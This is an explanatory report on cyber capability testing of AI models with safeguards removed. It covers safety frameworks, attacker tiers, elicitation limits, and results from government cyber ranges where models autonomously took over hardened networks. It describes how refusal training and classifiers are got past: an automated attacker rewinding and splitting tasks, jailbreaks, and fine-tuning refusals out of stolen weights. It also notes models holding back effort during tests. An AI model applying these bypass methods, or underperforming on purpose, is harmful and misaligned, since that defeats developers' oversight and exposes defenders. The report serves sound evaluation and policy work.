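# Helpful-only and pre-mitigation models as stand-ins for state-level access in cyber testing

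## What is a helpful-only or pre-mitigation model, and which safeguards does it lack?

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that its developer has trained to assist with any request, including those the public version would decline. A pre-mitigation model is a version that a developer tests before adding safety measures. The term comes from OpenAI's earlier safety documents. Both exist mainly for testing. Large language models can now find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, and developers and government institutes want to measure that ability without refusals interfering. Readers often take the results as a measure of what a determined attacker, and sometimes a state, could do.

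Whether that reading holds depends first on which safeguards the testers removed. Several layers of safeguards limit an ordinary user's access to a model's hacking ability, and test versions differ in which layers they lack.

### The layers of protection

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to filter hazardous material out of the text and code a model learns from. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone may download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the filters especially targeted hazardous biological knowledge, and that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose training data had not been cut in the same way. Filtering is probably even less useful in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders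 often rely on the same knowledge and techniques (OpenAI, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, 2025), and a model that had never seen insecure code would struggle to repair it.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In cybersecurity, OpenAI aims it at clear abuse and tries to keep the model useful for defence and education. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so any copy of those weights has the same tendency to refuse.

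This is not a strong barrier against a persistent attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an automated attacker's attempts to steer several Claude models through short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns, could rewind whenever the target blocked it, and could break a task into smaller pieces. It completed most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which has no filter that blocks hacking requests, but 5% with Fable 5, which has such filters. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually manage, so the drop reflects the blocking and not a lack of skill.

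Those filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and stop dangerous requests or outputs. Fable 5's cyber classifier works in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. Flagged traffic then goes to a second language model, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place on most interfaces.

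In a later post about these classifiers, Anthropic lists what they should block. Ransomware, other malware and data theft count as prohibited use. Penetration testing (authorised attacks that probe a client's defences), writing exploits and moving between machines inside a network count as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers also aim to block, although security professionals do such work every day. Debugging, patching and log analysis should pass. Anthropic also sets a safety margin, so the classifiers block some harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

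Monitoring and account enforcement work more slowly, but they mean that an attacker who evades a classifier once may still lose their account. Anthropic's launch announcement for the two models set a 30-day retention period for all traffic, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. OpenAI watches for suspicious activity across its products and considers how severe and repeated the activity is when deciding whether to act against a user.

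The outermost layer is control over who may use a model. A developer can check identities, admit only vetted organisations, or keep the model in-house. Classifiers, monitoring and access control together form the system-level safeguards. They operate outside the model, on infrastructure that the developer controls, so they do not restrict a copy of the weights that someone runs elsewhere.

### Five test subjects

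Developers can make a helpful-only model by leaving out refusal training or by training the model further until it stops refusing. Wallace and colleagues did the latter with gpt-oss. They added a stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that rewarded answers complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals of such prompts fell to nearly zero, while scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, held up. In the same study, they used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 model as an upper-bound stand-in for an attacker, not necessarily a state, who uses the public product and gets round its safeguards with clever prompts ("jailbreaking") or by splitting a harmful request into innocent ones.

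A pre-mitigation checkpoint is similar to a helpful-only model but is produced differently. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. If the developer saves it before adding refusal training, there is no refusal training to undo, although the copy may also lack some of the skill that later training adds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined early checkpoints of Claude Mythos 5, but "early" does not necessarily mean pre-mitigation, because an early checkpoint can still have had a good deal of refusal training.

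The third test subject is a safeguards-disabled configuration, which is the ordinary released model with its classifiers switched off. Its refusal training may be intact. When Anthropic ran Mythos 5 without classifiers on single harmful questions in 16 policy areas and seven languages, 97.09% of the responses were harmless. Because the test used single questions about many kinds of harm, it is weak evidence of how the model would behave in long hacking tasks, but a model that responds this way is not helpful-only.

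A trusted-access version, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, goes to vetted users and has fewer cyber restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, approved defenders can use GPT-5.5-Cyber to hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse engineer attacks, but OpenAI still blocks credential theft and malware writing.

The last type is a model retrained by someone who has obtained its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two other requirements for running the model without restriction: computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. Besides removing refusals, whoever holds the weights can train the model to be more skilled. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises for this purpose, simulating an adversary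 with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

| Test subject | Data filtering | Refusal training | Classifiers | Monitoring and bans | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | As in the released model | Left out or undone | Normally off | No obstacle to testers | Developer and invited testers |
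| Pre-mitigation checkpoint | As in the released model | Not yet added, or only in part | Not yet attached | No obstacle to testers | Developer and invited testers |
| Safeguards-disabled configuration | As in the released model | May remain in full | Off | No obstacle to testers | Developer and invited testers |
| Trusted-access version | As in the released model | Remains, perhaps loosened | Off or narrower for approved work | Remain | Vetted users |
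| Model retrained by a holder of the weights | Holder can add missing material | Undone | Absent | Absent | Whoever has the weights |

Published reports often use "safeguards off" or "without safeguards" for several of these rows. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers two of them. Its cyber scores come from Mythos 5 "with safeguards off", which means the ordinary model without the classifiers. For some of its biology tests, Anthropic used a separate helpful-only version because the ordinary model was prone to refuse and would have scored too low. It would therefore be wrong to describe the cyber results as coming from a helpful-only model.

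The slip may not change the numbers much here. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade a sample of test transcripts for refusals and half-hearted work, and a researcher checked those it flagged. In eight transcripts, the model considered refusing or held back some effort. All eight came from biology tests of the helpful-only version, and none from the sample's 500 cyber transcripts. Refusal training seems to have interfered little with those cyber tasks. Tasks that look more openly criminal could give a different result, so evaluators still need to report which version they tested.

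### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. It made Fable 5 generally available with the classifiers described above. It gave Mythos 5, with the cyber classifiers lifted, to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that defend critical software.

Fable 5's classifiers have a large effect on its measured hacking ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at it, after an average of 27 turns. Because flagged work passes to Opus 4.8, Anthropic treats the two models' cyber performance as nearly identical and publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The Mythos 5 scores describe what the weights it shares with Fable 5 can do, not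 what a member of the public gets from Fable 5 without defeating the classifiers.

Mythos 5 also belongs in two rows of the table. For Anthropic's testers it is a safeguards-disabled configuration, and for Glasswing partners it is a trusted-access version, with 30-day retention of traffic still in force. A model with "lifted" safeguards may still have some in place. For example, Anthropic planned a parallel programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the cyber ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one underlying model, with Fable open to all and Mythos open to organisations that apply and pass verification.

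### Terms from cyber testing

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a program or technique that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the software's maker nor the wider security community has identified or fixed. No patch exists, so even a carefully maintained system is exposed.

Test designers treat known and unknown flaws separately. In CyberGym, one of the benchmarks in Anthropic's system card, the model receives a general description of a known flaw and must reproduce it. In an in-house test built on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continuously checks open-source software for bugs, the model receives fully patched software and a starting point, but no hint about where a flaw might be. The second task is much closer to searching for zero-days.

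A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle. Its author hides a piece of secret text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness, and the player proves success by producing the text. Human competitions have used CTFs for years, and Wallace and colleagues took their puzzles from these competitions, sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. CTFs are easy to score, but they isolate one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion requires a long chain of steps, any of which can fail.

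Cyber ranges are meant to test the whole attack chain. A range is a simulated computer network in which the model must get from a starting point to a goal, such as stealing particular data or disrupting equipment, by linking exploits across several machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network, and its "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. A newer range, "Doing Life", resembles the company network but adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. AISI acknowledges that all three networks are small and that nobody defends them or acts on the detections the software records. The model also starts with a foothold and an objective, so it doesn't have to choose a target or break in.

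### Attacker tiers and the two meanings of "state"

Terms such as "sophisticated attacker" and "state-level" are vague without a scale. RAND's 2024 report provides one with five operational-capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of AI research secrets.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Other resources, and who typically operates at this level |
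|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure; hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure; individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; well-known criminal groups, and also insiders, who have less money but more access |
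| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Legal cover and interception of communications; many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure built over decades; the top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND designed the scale to describe attempts to steal model weights, not hacking with a model's help, so applying it to cyber tests takes some care. The categories are points on a continuum, and each includes the capacities of those below it. They classify operations, not actors, so an intelligence service that assigns two people to a minor target for a few weeks is running something close to OC2. The budgets can also mislead, because states reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, and RAND notes that one more attack costs them far less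 than the full cost of developing it.

None of the five test subjects corresponds to a tier. Removing refusals and classifiers changes what a model will do for its user, but it does not supply the hundred specialists, the year of work or the intercepted communications that define OC4. A lone hobbyist with a helpful-only model would otherwise have the same skills and resources as before.

"State" covers parties in very different positions. One is the government of the country where the developer is based. The developer may give that government access and work with it to decide who else gets in. Anthropic, for example, deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government and said it would consult that government on widening access. A friendly foreign government can get similar access, as AISI did with its early checkpoints. These governments may actually have access to a model without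 its usual safeguards.

The other party is a rival state, which would have to steal a model, retrain an open-weight one, misuse the public product or build its own. For a rival, a strong score from a helpful-only model therefore describes a capability that it would first have to obtain. RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign nation trying to copy the weights in secret. It adds that developers will find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. This means that a home government may also take weights that it has not been offered.

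## Why do developers and governments test without safeguards, and which attackers do they have in mind?

Developers test without safeguards mainly to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of skill at which it needs stronger protection. Most large AI developers publish a safety framework that sets out which severe dangers they test for and how they will respond if a model poses one, and these frameworks usually define the thresholds. Refusals would spoil the check because a model that can write an exploit but refuses to would score zero, the same as a model that can't write one. The model that refuses could still do harm once somebody found a way around its refusals.

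Developers broadly share this reasoning. They are much less specific about the attacker.

### OpenAI and the expected adversary

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, scored a model's risk before and after mitigation. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), separates the two assessments more sharply. OpenAI first determines whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" capability threshold, then judges in a separate report whether the safeguards are good enough. It also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which had not affected its decisions.

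OpenAI tests without refusals because it wants to approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" (its account of who might cause harm and how) could extract (section 3.1). It therefore runs the model at its most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). The tested version should almost never refuse on safety grounds, which may require a separate variant. How far testers go depends on the access attackers will have. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, for example, testers should also fine-tune the model (train it further), as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

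OpenAI says this testing approximates the high end of what it expects from people trying to misuse the model. That is a demanding standard, but how demanding depends on whom OpenAI expects. In biology, the High threshold refers to help for "novices" with basic technical training, and one way a model can reach the Critical threshold is by helping an expert. OpenAI defines the cyber thresholds by what the model can do, without specifying who is using it. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.

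### Anthropic on jailbreaks and stolen weights

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic told its testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were both possible, and therefore to test models without harmlessness training or other mechanisms that could hide a capability. At a minimum, they were to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

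Anthropic's policy tied its testing effort to "realistic attackers". Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could reach a threshold with widely accessible improvements, which it defined as techniques a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It also left some margin in case somebody stole or fine-tuned the model in the months after testing. This description of an attacker fits a competent criminal group better than a leading intelligence service, which has both custom infrastructure and confidential information.

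In version 2.2, Anthropic set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but not for hacking. It listed cyber operations as a capability that needed continuing assessment, including specialised tests. The rule about removing safeguards applied to assessments of the thresholds, so it did not strictly cover cyber testing.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, contains no instruction to test without safeguards and still has no cyber threshold. Weight theft now appears in recommendations for the whole industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a product or stealing its weights. The attackers become stronger as the models do:

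- For models that can help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic has individuals and relatively small teams in mind.
- For models that can help create novel ones, it considers well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.
- For models that can automate research and development, it includes users backed by "top-tier states".

Anthropic still tests models without safeguards, as the Mythos 5 cyber tests show. But this policy no longer commits it to the practice, so readers have to check each model's report to learn which version Anthropic tested. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, a California transparency law. The framework covers cyber offence and includes a tiered system for evaluating it.

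### Other developers and public bodies

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional mitigations. Testing the fully protected product could not show whether a model had reached such a level, because the definition applies to the model before those mitigations are added.

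The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes three points at which developers often test. They test before applying any safety measures to find the model's maximum cyber capability, then with safeguards in place to see how far these reduce harmful use. They test again as close to release as possible, because late training can add skill that the first round missed. The first result alone therefore does not describe the public product.

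AISI, a government tester, refers to maximum capability and to a capable human attacker. The second term specifies the attacker's skill but not whether they work for a state, for a gang or independently.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it requires independent external evaluators to test these models. A company can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Outside testers are useful because a developer that makes little effort to draw out its model's abilities will get a reassuring result.

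### The attackers named in the thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Most are variations on two scenarios, in which a model either enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out an attack from beginning to end without human help. The table shortens the wording and leaves out Microsoft's two lower levels and a Meta threshold on fraud.

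| Developer | What the model would have to do | Attacker named |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | A moderately skilled actor, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
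| Meta | Compromise a well-protected corporate network, or find and exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | None |
| Microsoft ("High") | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | A low-to-medium-skilled actor |
| Microsoft ("Critical") | Help find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enable novel strategies against hardened targets | A low-skilled actor in the first case, a well-resourced expert in the second |
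| OpenAI ("High") | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | None |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | None |

Only Microsoft's Critical level clearly includes the kind of attacker a state might employ. The Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally set no thresholds for what highly skilled, well-resourced groups could do with a model. Its example is advanced persistent threats, which are groups, often state-backed, that can stay inside a target's network for a long time. The Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms, but adds that they could also do great harm. The claim about value is reasonable while a model is weaker than a group's own specialists, but becomes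 less so as models improve. The claim about norms is harder to rely on, since some states already sponsor destructive attacks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document meant to satisfy California's law and the EU Code, is more specific about who would benefit. Its Tier 2 for cyber offence closely follows the High threshold, but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". Tier 3 follows the Critical threshold and again names no attacker. On RAND's scale, a small organisation is probably closer to an OC3 operation, with ten people, than to an OC5 operation, with a thousand. OpenAI's clearest description of the user behind a High-level cyber risk is therefore very different from a leading state.

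OpenAI, Anthropic and the Forum do not say in any of these documents that a model without safeguards represents a state attacker. That is an inference, but it has some basis, because states are among the parties most able to steal weights, and Anthropic gave weight theft as a reason to test without harmlessness training. However, the risk of theft only explains why testers would use the same kind of model a thief could have. They may not have matched a thief's skill, staff and patience.

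Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came closest to connecting tests with states. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of the model's weights, did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

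This is difficult to confirm by testing, because testers would need a good idea of both what the model can do and what a state programme can already do, much of which is secret. The standard also applied to models that had crossed the weapons or AI research thresholds, so Anthropic's expectation was not a finding about hacking.

### The ceiling argument

A test without safeguards can support a strong conclusion when the model fails. If the unrestricted model cannot do a dangerous task under conditions at least as favourable as any attacker would have, nobody can get the restricted version to do it either, even by defeating every safeguard.

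Testing without safeguards appeals to developers because it can support an argument that a model is too weak to cause severe harm, however well its safeguards work. OpenAI made this argument in April 2025, when it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Safety engineers call a structured argument of this type a safety case, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for cyber capabilities.

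The argument depends on testers doing at least as well as any attacker, and they may not. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, but it had missed standard methods despite being a safety-focused developer testing its own model under its own rules.

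Repeated attempts can make a rare success likely. If a model succeeds at a particular exploit in 1% of independent attempts, testers who try ten times will see only failures about 90% of the time (0.99 to the power of 10). An attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Repetition suits hacking because an exploit usually either works or does not, so the attacker can easily discard the failures. Real attempts are not fully independent. A defender may also notice 300 of them, but an attacker can often practise on a private copy of the software.

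Automated tests mostly measure a model working alone, but an expert may be able to supply the one step it can't manage. A model that fails every automated task could therefore still save a skilled team weeks of work. Researchers can measure this combined ability through what the Frontier Model Forum calls controlled trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others use only existing tools. The ceiling on a model's ability applies to the tested conditions, and extending it to every way an expert might work with the model takes further evidence.

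Test results also become less reliable over time, because scaffolds and prompting methods improve after a model's release. OpenAI accordingly treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Developers can still use the result to argue that an attacker could not reach some higher level, but they must add a margin based on estimates of how much the testers missed and how much methods will improve.

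Developers have found that margin hard to set. Anthropic's earlier policy set specific rules, such as a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a threshold. According to the changelog in its 2026 policy, Anthropic replaced these in October 2024 with more general requirements to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to make informal estimates of future progress. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict a precise buffer. OpenAI has sometimes handled the uncertainty by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out.

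A solved task supports a much weaker conclusion about attackers. It shows that the model has the ability, so the ceiling argument fails for that task, but it does not show who else could use that ability. The testers chose the target, built the scaffold, paid for the computing and removed the safeguards. In a capture-the-flag task, they also told the model what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a real attacker works with much less direction, and that some successes may come from published solutions in the training data.

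Under OpenAI's 2026 framework, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. If a model passes, OpenAI looks for other evidence, such as tests by human experts.

### How the results affect release

OpenAI puts the scores from automated tests into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. Under the Preparedness Framework, each automated test has a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation.

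A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and stronger security during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI may therefore still release a model that scores high when tested without safeguards, but it must show in a Safeguards Report that the remaining risk is low enough. It might argue that attackers cannot get past the refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

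The case for releasing a model below the threshold depends on the test without safeguards and on how fully testers elicited the model's capabilities. Once a model crosses the threshold, the case depends on how well its safeguards resist attack, which testers cannot measure on a model without them.

Anthropic's process used to work in a similar way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 rewrite, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

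Under version 3.4, the same two people approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report must present the evidence on its models' capabilities, describe the protections and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The policy has no cyber threshold, so no hacking score triggers a fixed response. Anthropic can still respond to such scores, and it did put cyber classifiers on Fable 5.

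Company leaders have considerable room for judgement in applying their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies, found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It was also unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

OpenAI may also adjust its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI could therefore release two models with different levels of protection even if they had the same score on a cyber test run without safeguards.

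## What have cyber tests without safeguards found?

During 2026, the strongest models tested on AISI's cyber ranges went from completing a small, weakly defended practice network in some attempts to taking over a hardened one in every completed run. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the two cyber thresholds in its framework. Safeguard settings varied across these results. AISI disabled cyber safeguards for its newest range, OpenAI ran one of its main benchmarks on a trusted-access version, and several results were published without a stated setting.

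### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's test The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

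The same model failed on Cooling Tower, the industrial range. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time by chance. The first solves of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates, which means a score can go out of date without any new release.

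OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The news site gentic.news reported that AISI first counted 2 successes in 10 attempts. AISI later gave 3 of 10 without explaining the change, but a difference of one success is small. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same on expert capture-the-flag tasks, at 71.4% and 68.6% according to gentic.news. AISI itself had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so the tasks or the runs probably differed.

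AISI does not state in either post which safeguards, if any, were off for these models. This matters more for interpreting the failures than the successes, since any safeguards still running did not prevent the successes. An attempt could have ended at step 20 because the model refused, a request was blocked or the model lacked the skill to continue, and the published totals do not separate these cases.

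### How token budgets change the score

On the ranges, AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models kept getting further as the token limit rose, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, so AISI expects it would do better with more tokens.

For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI set a much lower cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Mythos Preview still completed the six longest of these tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so its earlier failures were due to the token limit.

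The cap also affects AISI's estimates of how quickly models are improving. AISI rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate this length.

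The exact doubling time is uncertain because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for those. The overall pace is more certain, because the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, found a similar rate.

### Zero Energy

When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security architecture.

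*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a network with three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research. Each part has its own Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling accounts and permissions. The network's protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI planted no weak route through this one for models to find.

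Each model started on a Linux machine with hacking tools and access to the network, but no login details for it. Its goal was to gain control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network by recovering the Administrator account's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can often use instead of the password. AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance.

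| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solve | No solve |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) does not give the number of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July. It does report AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

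GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That run made the headlines, but the median run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, AISI spent those months building the test rather than trying to pass it, and it did not time human attackers on the same network.

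Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than 3 or 6 in 10. A model that solved the range 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of solving it twelve times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%.

The attack is also cheap, even for a hobbyist. On RAND's scale, a hobbyist's operation (OC1) has a budget of up to $1,000, enough for five median runs. A hobbyist who could not repeat the attack would be held back by lack of access to the unrestricted model, not by cost.

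AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. It had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes that AISI had not deliberately placed there.

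In AISI's Zero Energy test, a mistake in the router's configuration accidentally gave the models a head start by letting them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines as intended. They still had no login details and had to take over the research systems. But AISI treats the result as starting from "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold, so the test has not yet shown that a model can break into such a network from outside. In the next version, AISI will test starting from outside and from inside the network separately.

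Some defences were also weaker than a careful company's would be. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly on the simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. So the models' success does not prove they could defeat fully updated Windows systems with every protection running.

Constantin dates AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, before OpenAI released the model. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team says it tested all three models with "cyber safeguards disabled" and warns that the results do not reflect public use. The abstract does not specify whether this means classifiers, refusal training or both. Thesis9 takes it to mean both, which would make these models close to helpful-only for hacking.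 The difference probably had little effect on the two Astra models, which solved every run and so could hardly have refused often. It could matter for Sol, because some of its failures might be refusals if AISI removed only the classifiers.

### OpenAI's Critical finding for Astra

OpenAI had reached its own view of Astra three months earlier. It had rated previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. A model meets that threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions, one on zero-day exploits and the other on novel attacks.

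Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen material about these flaws in training, so it built an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently, labelled June to August 2026. Astra exploited these flaws to run its own code far more often than Sol did, and used far fewer output tokens. During this testing, it also found two zero-days and used them in an attack.

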